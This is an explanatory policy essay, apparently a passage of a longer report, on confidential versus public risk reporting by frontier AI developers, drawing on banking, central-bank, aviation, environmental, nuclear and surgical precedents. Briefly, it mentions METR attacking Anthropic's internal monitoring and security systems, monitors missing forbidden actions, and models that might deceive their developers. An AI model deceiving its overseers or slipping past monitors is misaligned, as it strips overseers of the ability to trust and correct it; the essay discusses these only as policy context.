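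In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states from regulating AI model development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The public might therefore still get some information about these risks, but under federal rules.

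*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that senators were negotiating a different bill in September. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of some unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether companies would still have to publish their risk assessments. As of 4 November, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to 張.

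A federal law that gave an agency access to confidential reports but dropped the states' publication rules would move the United States closer to the EU's arrangement. Officials might learn more than they do now, while the public would depend on voluntary system cards and whatever companies published under the EU's Code. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

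Federal rules could affect incident reporting even if they don't override state law. California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule instead of the state's. New York would still require those developers to send the state a copy of each report. California's law has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving the reports it needs for its annual summary.

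The table shows the rules for large developers as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Start | What the public receives | What goes to the regulator in confidence | Public information about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; summary of risk assessments for each released model | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 15 days | Anonymised annual report from January 2027 |
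| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same as California, plus a list of registered developers | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 72 hours | Anonymised annual report from January 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 72 hours | Anonymised annual report from January 2029 |
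| EU Code of Practice | August 2025, for companies that sign | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, if necessary | Full framework and Model Reports; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | None required |
| Voluntary practice | Each company decides | System cards or model cards; Anthropic's risk reports | Whatever the company chooses to share | Whatever the company chooses to announce |

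## Why would a company tell a regulator what it would not tell the public?

A company may report a weakness to a regulator and hide it from the public because the confidential report does it less harm. CEIOPS relied on this idea when it kept ORSA results private, but gave no argument for it. The economist Edward Simpson Prescott had argued for it in the case of American banks a year earlier, in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008).

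*The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) restates the argument without the mathematics. American supervisors examine most banks at least once a year, rate them from one (best) to five, and keep the ratings secret. The supervisors depend partly on what banks tell them. A bank that admits to a problem has to deal with the supervisor and, if the supervisor publishes its findings, with the market's reaction too. That reaction worries troubled banks but not healthy ones, so publication cuts off information when the supervisor most needs it. The supervisor must then accept worse information or spend more to collect better information.

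Prescott worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, part of the central bank that supervises many of these banks, so his employer had an interest in the answer. For an insurer or an AI developer, the argument needs four premises:

1. Publishing a weakness costs the company sales, investors, lawsuits or reputation.
2. Telling a regulator costs it less.
3. The company knows things the regulator cannot find out alone.
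4. The regulator will act on what it learns.

### What publication costs

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) write in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that an AI developer reporting safety information risks exposing its commercial secrets, damaging its reputation and being sued. If its competitors don't report, it takes these risks alone.

Reports on AI models that developers use internally carry further risks. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that a company could attract unwelcome scrutiny by revealing that its models work with little human oversight. If it disclosed that it had moved a large amount of computing power to its own research, competitors might speed up theirs.

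Gatzert and Heidinger found that share prices fell at weakly capitalised insurers, which gives a rough measure of the cost of public disclosure. A mutual whose reports have few readers has much less to fear from it.

But confidentiality doesn't reliably prevent these harms. Documents leak, and courts can order companies to hand them over. Silicon Valley Bank's secret ratings came out after it collapsed in March 2023. In 2024, a leak revealed that 11 of 22 large American banks had only a "fair" rating for operational risk and governance (Mehran and Spatt, 2024, *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*).

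Mehran and Spatt add that neither this leak nor another in October 2023 caused a bank run or disturbed the market. They conclude that the danger of runs is probably a myth. This goes too far, because depositors cannot tell from a total of 11 out of 22 which banks to leave. But managers who know about such leaks have less reason to rely on a promise of secrecy.

### What a regulator can do to the company

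A regulator can punish a company for what it admits, or impose other costs such as a capital add-on. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that confidential reporting can limit the damage to a developer's public reputation but cannot stop a regulator from finding the developer's practices inadequate.

A manager may even fear the regulator more than the public. The regulator receives the report and has a duty to read it, whereas a lawsuit happens only if someone reads the report, suffers a loss and decides to sue.

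Developers seem to prefer telling governments in confidence. Under its safety framework, Google DeepMind aims to share relevant information with government authorities, subject to adequate confidentiality, if a model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes the framework, gave the company only 50% for this kind of information sharing, because words such as "may" and "aim to" commit it to little.

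Legislators can also make reporting less risky for companies without making it secret. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbors, which would protect a company from legal liability resulting from its reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise suggests that systems for reporting harmful incidents may work better with safe harbors or other incentives. A safe harbor would remove the fear of lawsuits, but a company could still lose customers over what it disclosed.

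### What only the company knows

Even bank supervisors with permanent offices inside the largest banks cannot see everything that happens there. Officials who oversee AI developers usually see far less. Charnock and colleagues note that a company's reports about its internal models and the systems around them are hard to confirm without access to both, and a developer could understate the risks.

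An outsider with access to a company's systems can discover weaknesses that the company has missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic could not have reported because it did not know about them. A regulator that can inspect for itself therefore depends less on the company's candor.

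What employees know can also differ from what the company writes down. Suppose a researcher finds that a monitoring system misses one forbidden action in ten. Because a court might later obtain any internal document, the company's lawyers may ask the researcher to describe the result as "an opportunity to strengthen monitoring". The regulator then receives the softened version even if the final report is confidential.

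If companies write every draft with lawyers in mind, confidentiality gains the regulator very little. The regulator can partly get around this by interviewing the researcher or asking for raw test results. It also matters who writes the report. Charnock and colleagues leave that choice to each company because developers' structures differ so much.

### What if the regulator does nothing?

A candid report protects people only if the regulator acts on it. Mehran and Spatt cite an estimate that Silicon Valley Bank was effectively insolvent by 22 September 2022, nearly six months before it failed. According to testimony to Congress, the bank's supervisors had struggled to do their job for more than 18 months.

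Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that examiners often delay a downgrade because they fear being wrong, sometimes for several quarters, even when a bank is clearly in poor condition. Examiners also expect the bank's managers, and perhaps their own superiors, to challenge a downgrade that isn't backed by overwhelming evidence. Supervisors may warn a large bank more than once that a downgrade is coming instead of imposing it. Political connections can cause further delay.

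Publication might push a hesitant supervisor to act. In *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), Mehran and Spatt argue that outsiders might have raised the alarm about Silicon Valley Bank had they known more about its positions and uninsured deposits. But they concede that publishing the supervisors' own assessments would probably not have helped, because those assessments were inadequate.

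Prescott and Slivinski recognise the problem in a footnote. They write that publication may force a supervisor to act early, but only if the supervisor has good reason to publish accurate information. They suggest auditing the supervisor after a bank fails. This would preserve secrecy while the bank is operating, but an audit after an AI catastrophe would come too late for the victims.

### Why an active regulator is harder to confide in

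The candor argument works only if the regulator acts on bad news without making companies regret reporting it. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, examines this difficulty with a mathematical model of a bank and its supervisor. Unlike Prescott, he assumes that investors can see the supervisor's interventions, such as requiring a bank to raise capital, even if its findings are secret.

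In Berlin's model, a bank knows whether it is strong or weak. A weak bank can admit this, or it can claim to be strong and hope the supervisor's own checks don't expose it. The supervisor can do no more to a bank caught lying than make it raise the capital it should have had anyway. To make honesty worthwhile, the supervisor must excuse banks that admit weakness from raising this capital at least as often as lying banks would escape detection.

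Suppose the supervisor demands extra capital from a bank that claims to be strong only if its checks show that the bank is weak. If the checks catch 60% of the weak banks that lie, the other 40% avoid the extra capital. The supervisor must therefore let at least 40% of the banks that admit they are weak operate without the extra capital they need, or weak banks would do better by lying. If the checks catch only 20% of those that lie, this minimum rises to 80%.

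At some point the harm from this leniency outweighs the benefit of candor. Berlin finds that publication is more likely to be the better policy when the supervisor's own checks are inaccurate. Under publication, the supervisor gives up on frank confessions, spends more on monitoring and sets capital requirements that fit each bank less well. Under secrecy, a supervisor with inaccurate checks would have to let most weak banks carry on in exchange for their candor.

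Solvency II resembles Berlin's model more than Prescott's, because capital add-ons become public even though ORSA results do not. The informal add-ons that EIOPA criticised could be a form of the leniency Berlin describes, though EIOPA did not say supervisors agreed to them in exchange for candor.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. The numbers are an illustration and not estimates. A company knows of a weakness and must decide whether to report it. Reporting costs the company *C*. If the company hides the weakness, there is a chance *p* that someone will catch it, and it then pays a penalty *F*, which includes fines, lawsuits and lost trust. The company reports if

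*C* < *p* × *F*.

Suppose the penalty is 20, a confidential report costs the company 2, and a public one costs 10. The company will report confidentially if its chance of being caught is above 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, but publicly only if that chance is above 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5, it will tell the regulator but not the public, as the candor argument predicts.

If the chance is only 0.05, the company expects to lose 1 by hiding the weakness and 2 by disclosing it in confidence. Confidentiality reduces the loss from disclosure, but not by enough to give the company a reason to disclose.

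So far, the chance of being caught has been the same under both rules, but publication may increase it. An employee who reads a false statement on the company's website can recognise and report it, but may never see what the company told the regulator. Outside researchers can test published claims about a model they can use. A customer may notice that the report leaves out an incident they remember.

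| Chance of being caught if the report is confidential | Chance if the report is public | Confidential rule | Public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | Hides | Hides |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | Reports | Hides |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | Hides | Reports |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | Reports | Reports |

In the third row, the ranking reverses. The regulator alone is unlikely to catch the company, but help from readers and whistleblowers raises the expected cost of hiding to 11, above the cost of 10 for a public report. With these numbers, the ranking reverses only if publicity raises the chance of being caught from below 0.1 to above 0.5, which is a large increase to expect from a document that few people may read. The reversal is most plausible where the regulator is weak and outsiders can check the claims.

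Outsiders can check far more about a released AI model than about one used only inside the company. If a developer claims that its public chatbot refuses to help with weapons, thousands of people can try to prove it wrong. If it claims that its staff review everything an internal model does, almost nobody except those staff can contradict it. The theoretical model therefore gives some support to California's decision to treat released and internal AI models differently.

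Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published frameworks create a written record that regulators and others can use against them. In the model, a written record makes a company more likely to be caught, but only if someone can compare the record with what the company did.

A legislator can also raise the penalty. Mehran and Spatt criticise Prescott for leaving out the benefits of market discipline, and argue that where those benefits exist, the answer is to publish, and to punish dishonest banks more heavily. If the penalty in the example rises from 20 to 100, a company will report publicly once its chance of being caught exceeds 0.1, the same threshold as for a confidential report under the lower penalty.

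But very large penalties may not be credible. Berlin assumes that a supervisor would find it hard to impose a penalty that badly damaged the bank and the economy. If penalties were unlimited, confidentiality would always be better in his model, because the supervisor could get the truth at almost no cost. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million, so most of the harm to a company caught hiding a risk would have to come from lost trust.

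### Companies that prefer not to look

In the model, the company already knows about its weakness, but in practice companies decide how hard to look for weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Charnock and colleagues have a similar concern about pressure to publish information on internal governance.

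Suppose a new test has a 50% chance of revealing a weakness, and the company would save 6 by fixing it early. The test is worth 3 on average. If reporting a weakness in confidence costs the company 2, the average cost is 1, so the test is worthwhile. If publishing it costs 10, the average cost is 5, and the company is better off not running the test.

Raising the penalty for hiding known weaknesses doesn't help when a company has skipped the test and so has no findings to hide. A law could require the test, but it is hard to specify in advance how creative or persistent the testers should be. The risk that companies will avoid testing may be a better reason for confidentiality than the risk that they will lie, because a skipped test, unlike a false statement, leaves very little evidence for an investigator to find later.

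### Why companies might publish bad news anyway

One line of economic theory suggests that companies would reveal almost everything without being required to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds up to 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows how many are inside. He may say as little as he likes but cannot lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty.

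Economists call this unraveling. The seller with the fullest box reveals its contents, the seller with the next fullest then has a reason to do the same, and so on until only the worst stay silent. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for anyone trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated company dealing with its regulator. If the regulator can tell that the company has withheld something, the regulator's best response is "extreme skepticism", or assuming the worst, so the company does best to reveal everything.

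A regulator can draw conclusions from what a company leaves out, even when reports are confidential. A blank cell in a standard table is easy to notice, and the supervisor can treat it as bad news until the insurer explains it. But officials may not realise that anything is missing from a free-form summary, like those that developers send to Cal OES.

Unraveling occurs only under demanding conditions. Companies must be unable to lie, and *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that in practice this requires strong laws against fraud. Readers must also be suspicious enough of silence. *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin in which readers were not suspicious enough.

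For every company to disclose, disclosure must also be free. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if it has a cost, companies with middling news may stay silent too. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and revealing the number costs the seller as much as 10 apples are worth. Sellers with more than 20 apples will reveal the number and the rest will stay silent, so buyers will expect a silent seller's box to hold 10. A seller with exactly 20 gets the value of 10 apples either by staying silent or by revealing the number and bearing the cost. If disclosure costs as much as 30 apples are worth, everyone with fewer than 60 stays silent.

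The more disclosure would harm a company, the less readers can infer from its silence. An AI developer that publishes nothing about its internal models may be hiding a serious danger, may be protecting a research plan from competitors, or may not have tested the models for dangers.

Prescott used unraveling to argue that banks, too, should not be allowed to publish their examination ratings. If they could, every bank with a one, the best rating, would advertise it. Banks with a two would then publish theirs to avoid being mistaken for threes, and so on until only the worst ratings were secret. A troubled bank that expected this would be less frank with its supervisor during the examination. American law therefore forbids banks to release their ratings without the supervisor's permission.

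Solvency II has no such ban on ORSA results. If strong insurers started to publish theirs, weaker ones might come under pressure to follow, and managers might write the next ORSA with the public in mind.

This pressure is currently weaker for AI developers because readers cannot easily verify a company's claim that its risk is low. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Patients cannot check what "best" means, so the claim doesn't force other doctors to reveal anything. Grossman's remedy for such cases is a warranty. A seller who can't prove that a car is well built can still promise to pay if it breaks down, but no AI developer could credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe.

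The pressure to disclose would grow if a regulator began to rate developers' safety. A company with a good rating would want to publish it, and competitors that didn't publish theirs would find it harder to explain why. A regulator that wanted to keep its ratings confidential would need a rule like the one for American banks, but it could still let developers publish their own risk assessments, as Anthropic does.

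## Does confidentiality in fact make reports more candid?

Outside researchers can't normally compare insurers' ORSA reports with their SFCRs, because they can't see the ORSA reports. Supervisors can compare the two, but even they couldn't tell from the comparison whether confidentiality makes reports more candid. The rules require different content in each report, so an insurer may leave its ORSA results out of its SFCR for reasons other than concealment. In AI, METR has read material that Anthropic left out of a public risk report, but this can't show what Anthropic would have written if it had expected to publish everything.

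A good test would compare what the same people report about the same things, first in private and then in public. The closest examples come from central banking, aviation, factories, nuclear plants and heart surgery. They suggest that publicity makes people more guarded when they talk to each other but can also make them prepare more carefully. Confidentiality is rarely the only reason people admit mistakes, since they usually also have some protection from punishment or expect an inspector to find out anyway.

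Secrecy limits who can read a report, while immunity limits the punishment for what it reveals, whoever reads it. Inspection raises the chance that someone will discover a problem the reporter left out. In the earlier model of a company deciding whether to report, secrecy and immunity reduce the harm the company expects from reporting a problem, and inspection makes hiding the problem riskier.

| Case | Secrecy | Immunity | Inspection |
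|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve meetings | Ended in 1993, with a five-year delay | None | No change |
| Pilots' reports to NASA | Covers names but not most of the content | Limited | The aviation regulator can still investigate |
| Companies' environmental audits | In some US states | In some US states | State and federal inspectors |
| Nuclear plant evaluations | Closed to the public | None | Visiting industry teams and resident government inspectors |
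| Heart surgeons' results | Ended when states published death rates | None | New York checked hospitals' data |

### The transcripts that were supposed to be gone

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993 most of them learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon extended the policy to future meetings, with a five-year delay.

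Researchers can therefore read what committee members said when they thought no outsider would know, and what the same people said after the change in 1993. Nobody gained immunity or faced new inspections at that time, so the change comes close to isolating the effect of secrecy. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

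*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) offers some support for this warning. It examined how often members spoke against Greenspan's proposed interest rate between 1989 and 1997, and found that they did so less often after 1993, even after accounting for economic conditions and the Fed's own inflation forecasts.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) gives the raw counts for voting members from data that Meade collected. It leaves out 1993, a year for which it is unclear what members expected.

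| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions and votes recorded | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Spoken disagreements | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| Spoken disagreements by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| Votes against the proposal | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| Votes against by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |

The Fed published members' votes both before and after 1993, so the release of the transcripts gave members no new reason to vote with the chairman. Yet votes against Greenspan fell by more than spoken disagreements did. This complicates the candor argument, because members may simply have agreed with him more. Meade and Stasavage tested for this and found no effect of the release on votes in their statistical model. Their conclusion about candor therefore depends on how well the model separates publicity from everything else that changed in the 1990s, and the model is based on few dissents.

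Another possibility is that members still disagreed, but outside the formal meetings. Before those meetings, Greenspan used to talk to the governors, who worked in the same building in Washington. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks did not take part. Swank and colleagues argue that publication pushed the real debate into these unrecorded talks. The counts fit this explanation, since spoken disagreements fell by 71% among governors but only 29% (from 31 to 22) among the regional presidents. However, the best account of the talks comes from a governor who joined in 1996, so it can't show that publication started them.

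The pattern lasted, and only four of the 208 dissenting votes that Federal Reserve governors cast between 1957 and 2013 came after 1993, according to figures in Calomiris (2020). Calomiris thinks members negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. An AI company could similarly discuss its most serious doubts by phone and write down only what everyone has agreed to say.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, compares what members said in meetings with how they voted. According to her corrected figures for 1989 to 1997, voting members spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposals 11.8% of the time but voted against them only 7.5% of the time. Meade also cites a larger gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where justices disagreed in 40% of private conference votes and 9% of published decisions. People seem to show less disagreement in public, but they may have reasons other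 than fear, such as wanting to support a chairman who has to defend the decision to Congress.

### Less spontaneous, but better prepared

Disagreement is only one sign of a frank discussion. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the transcripts more fully. They followed the 19 members who were serving when the news broke and analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy after weeks of preparation. In the second, they responded to Greenspan's proposal and had more room to improvise.

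After 1993, members made 16% fewer statements in the policy discussion and asked 29% fewer questions. They also spoke about 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. The meetings had become more like a series of prepared speeches. But members' tendency to disagree, which the software estimated from the topics they talked about, did not change significantly on average.

These averages could reflect other changes, such as the economic recovery or a trend toward more technical economics. The Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newcomers still have reputations to make, so publicity should affect them more than people who have worked at the Fed for decades.

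After the rule change, newcomers used more numbers in describing the economy and covered a wider range of topics, compared with colleagues who had 20 more years of experience. In the policy discussion, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower agenda and became slightly less likely to disagree with Greenspan. The researchers found almost none of these differences when they repeated the analysis with an imaginary rule change in October 1990, so the original results are less likely to reflect an existing trend.

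Hansen and colleagues weighed the better preparation against the lost frankness by measuring influence, meaning how well a member's topics predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over what Greenspan discussed at the following meeting. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was probably larger than the loss from conformity.

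This gives some support to publication, but influence is an indirect measure, because colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything true from it. The evidence of conformity is also fragile. The difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer significant when the researchers replaced their predicted measure of disagreement with the one Meade and Stasavage had used.

In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) looked at a longer period, from 1978 to 2007, and counted sentences containing words that people use when they give reasons. These made up 14.3% of sentences before publication and 18.6% afterwards, but most of the shift began when Greenspan became chairman in 1987. After the researchers accounted for who was chairman and other influences, publication had no significant effect. Members used less informal language at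 first, but this largely wore off. The word counts don't measure arguments that members decided not to make.

*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), the newest of these studies, uses a mathematical model of the committee and data from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. Publicity reduced dissent but raised the overall chance of a correct recommendation. It helped in recessions but did harm in booms.

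Iaryczower and colleagues think disagreement fell mainly because members hid their personal leanings towards high or low interest rates to look competent and unbiased. If so, some of that disagreement was prejudice, and the public lost little when it disappeared. But the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about which policy was right at the time, so I take it as a reason to doubt the value of counting dissents rather than as proof that publicity improves decisions.

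### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a close call on the approach to an airport near Washington. The airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. That December TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain on the same approach, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following May. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA soon asked the space agency NASA to receive the reports because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The system's newsletter, NASA's *CALLBACK*, lists the system's principles as voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

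Unlike confidentiality under Solvency II, confidentiality here only hides people's identities. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, return the part of the form that identifies the reporter and destroy the original. They then put many of the reports in a database that anyone can search.

The FAA also promises limited immunity. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the terms. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence, provided that:

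- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The returned slip is that proof. So a pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, and suspects that a controller noticed, has a good reason to file even if they don't care about secrecy. They get the immunity for filing on time, regardless of how much they admit.

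The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, or 106,087 for the year. By then it had collected more than two million. These figures show that people will report their own errors in large numbers under the right conditions, but not how much confidentiality contributes, because confidentiality and immunity have both been in place since the 1970s. Other factors also affect the volume. Online forms have made filing much easier, and reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

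NASA credits the steady supply of reports to the combination of confidentiality and protection from punishment. To separate their effects, researchers would need a period or country in which pilots had only one of these protections.

The reports do lead to repairs. After one about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport promised to repaint and enlarge the cross that marked a closed area. But more candor also means more to read. Linda Connell, then the system's director, told InvestigateWest that all reports got an initial review within three days, but her staff of about ten part-time experts could fully process only 20% of them.

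### Companies that audit their own pollution

Companies may behave differently from individual pilots. Many American companies audit their factories to check that they comply with environmental law. In the early 1990s, some complained that honesty had cost them money. The brewer Coors, for example, was fined after it studied its own emissions and told Colorado's regulators that the emissions were much higher than anyone had realised.

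In 1993, Oregon passed the first law protecting companies that audit their own compliance with environmental rules, and 26 more states had followed by the time *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies* surveyed these laws. Some laws gave audits a privilege, which let a company withhold an audit from the public, and often from regulators, and stopped anyone from using it in court. Others gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they found in an audit and disclosed. Some states offered both.

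*State Environmental Audit Privileges* (1997) describes a debate similar to the one CEIOPS faced. Supporters thought that a promise of confidentiality would lead companies to examine themselves more thoroughly, and opponents objected to the secrecy. A privilege goes further than the ORSA rules because it can keep the document from the supervisor as well as the public. It therefore protects candor inside the company without necessarily informing the authorities.

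The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed factories and other facilities to find out whether the laws worked. Stoner and Miller (1999) analysed the results in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws* and reported that the laws had not changed how much companies audited themselves or how often they disclosed violations. Stoner and Miller worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had opposed such laws for years, so they were hardly neutral, though the survey was not the EPA's. The finding may also be weak evidence of what full protection would do, because even if a state promised not to punish a company, the EPA could still enforce federal law against it.

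In data on toxic emissions, privilege seems to have been associated with less pollution and less need for enforcement, perhaps because companies audited more and fixed what they found. Sweeping immunity seems to have been associated with more pollution, probably because it reduced the expected penalty for breaking the law. These effects are hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that the laws did not change auditing. If they are real, secrecy and immunity can have opposite effects on safety, even though both make it easier to be honest.

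The EPA's own audit policy, adopted in 1995, reduces penalties without granting a privilege. A company that finds a violation, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. Many companies have used the policy, but Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found that they mostly disclosed minor violations. More than 90% of the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping. A missing record can conceal something serious, but the policy still seems to encourage companies to disclose minor violations more than major ones.

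Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Regulators may inspect the facilities with the most violations, so the link with inspection may not be entirely causal. But it suggests that a company becomes more candid when it thinks the regulator may find the problem first, which is a motive that secrecy can't provide.

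### Nuclear plants and the court that accepted the candor argument

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants. Its teams, which include staff from other plants, visit roughly every two years. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. INPO gives the results to the company's management and does not publish them.

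INPO also writes accounts of significant events at plants so that others can learn from them. It gave these accounts voluntarily to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, on condition that they stayed confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act. INPO objected that plant staff would be less forthcoming if the public could read what they said.

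In 1992 a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the government may keep commercial information secret if a company provided it voluntarily and would not normally release it to the public. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop providing it. It kept a stricter test for withholding information that companies have to submit. Companies can't refuse to hand over a compulsory report, but they might write a worse one if it could be made public.

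The judges found the candor argument plausible, but they had no pair of secret and public reports to compare, so the ruling doesn't show that the argument is correct. The ruling also concerned accounts of events, not INPO's evaluations of plants.

Defenders of INPO can point out that emergency shutdowns at American nuclear plants became much rarer in the decades after 1979. But keeping reports confidential from the public was only one of many changes. The government tightened its rules and stationed its own inspectors at the plants. INPO's teams could see problems for themselves, and chief executives learned how their plants compared with the others, which must have embarrassed some of them. Poor grades could also raise a plant's insurance costs.

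Even candid private reports did not always get problems fixed. INPO had repeatedly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

### What surgeons did when their results became public

Publication can also change what people do, not just what they write. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse. But a surgeon can often see that a patient is frail in ways the adjustment doesn't account for.

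*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states between 1987 and 1994. After the report cards were published, the patients who received bypass operations in New York and Pennsylvania were healthier than before, relative to other states. Sicker patients did worse and their treatment cost more. The researchers concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. The one benefit they found was that the sickest patients became more likely to go to the hospitals best able to treat them.

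Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that New York hospitals reported far more patients with conditions such as chronic lung disease once the state used this information to adjust the death rates. Some hospitals may have started keeping proper records. Others may have exaggerated, since a death counted for less if the patient was recorded as sicker. New York checked samples of the data against medical records, but hospitals still had a reason to report a condition in doubtful cases.

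This case is weak evidence on whether surgeons would have been more candid in private, because there was no confidential report to compare with the public one and deaths are difficult to hide. It does show that people who can't easily change a published result may change the work that produces it.

### How close is any of this to an AI developer?

A finished AI risk report is more like the Fed members' prepared remarks on the economy than their policy debate. The developer has time to gather evidence, and may gather more if it expects critical readers. The drafts and arguments behind the report are more like the policy debate, which publicity made less lively. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, whose interest-rate committee debates freely on one day and gives prepared statements the next. The Bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay.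 A developer could likewise publish its finished report and keep the internal debate private.

But Fed members mostly discussed the economy, not flaws in a product they were selling. The five-year delay also protected them. An AI report published after five years would describe a model that hardly anyone still used. Publishing it within weeks would be far more useful to readers but also far riskier for the company, so a developer would probably become more guarded than the Fed members did.

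The aviation system suits a developer's employees better than the developer itself. An engineer who accidentally gives a model access to the wrong computers is in a similar position to a pilot who misreads an altitude, and might report the mistake for similar reasons. Removing names can hide one pilot among many thousands, but it can't do much to hide one of a handful of companies, especially if the report describes a model that everyone in the industry would recognise.

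Factories are a closer comparison in another way, because the company reports its own conduct to an authority that can punish it. But an inspector can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, while no such measurement exists for the chance that a model will deceive its developer. A regulator that offered leniency to AI companies might therefore receive many admissions about late paperwork and very few about dangerous models.

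Nuclear power's risks are the most similar to those of frontier AI, because a few companies run complicated technology that could cause a disaster. Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have some of the same interest in each other's safety, but they compete fiercely. Most American nuclear operators in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they could show their problems to another plant's staff without losing customers. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models would give away much more.

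The surgeons' response would be the easiest for an AI developer to copy. A hospital could not decide whether a death counted, but a developer often chooses its own tests and can drop one likely to produce an alarming result. In California, it can also keep a worrying model for internal use, in which case its risk assessment goes only to the state. That might be safer than releasing the model, but the published reports would then cover only the models the company was comfortable showing the public.

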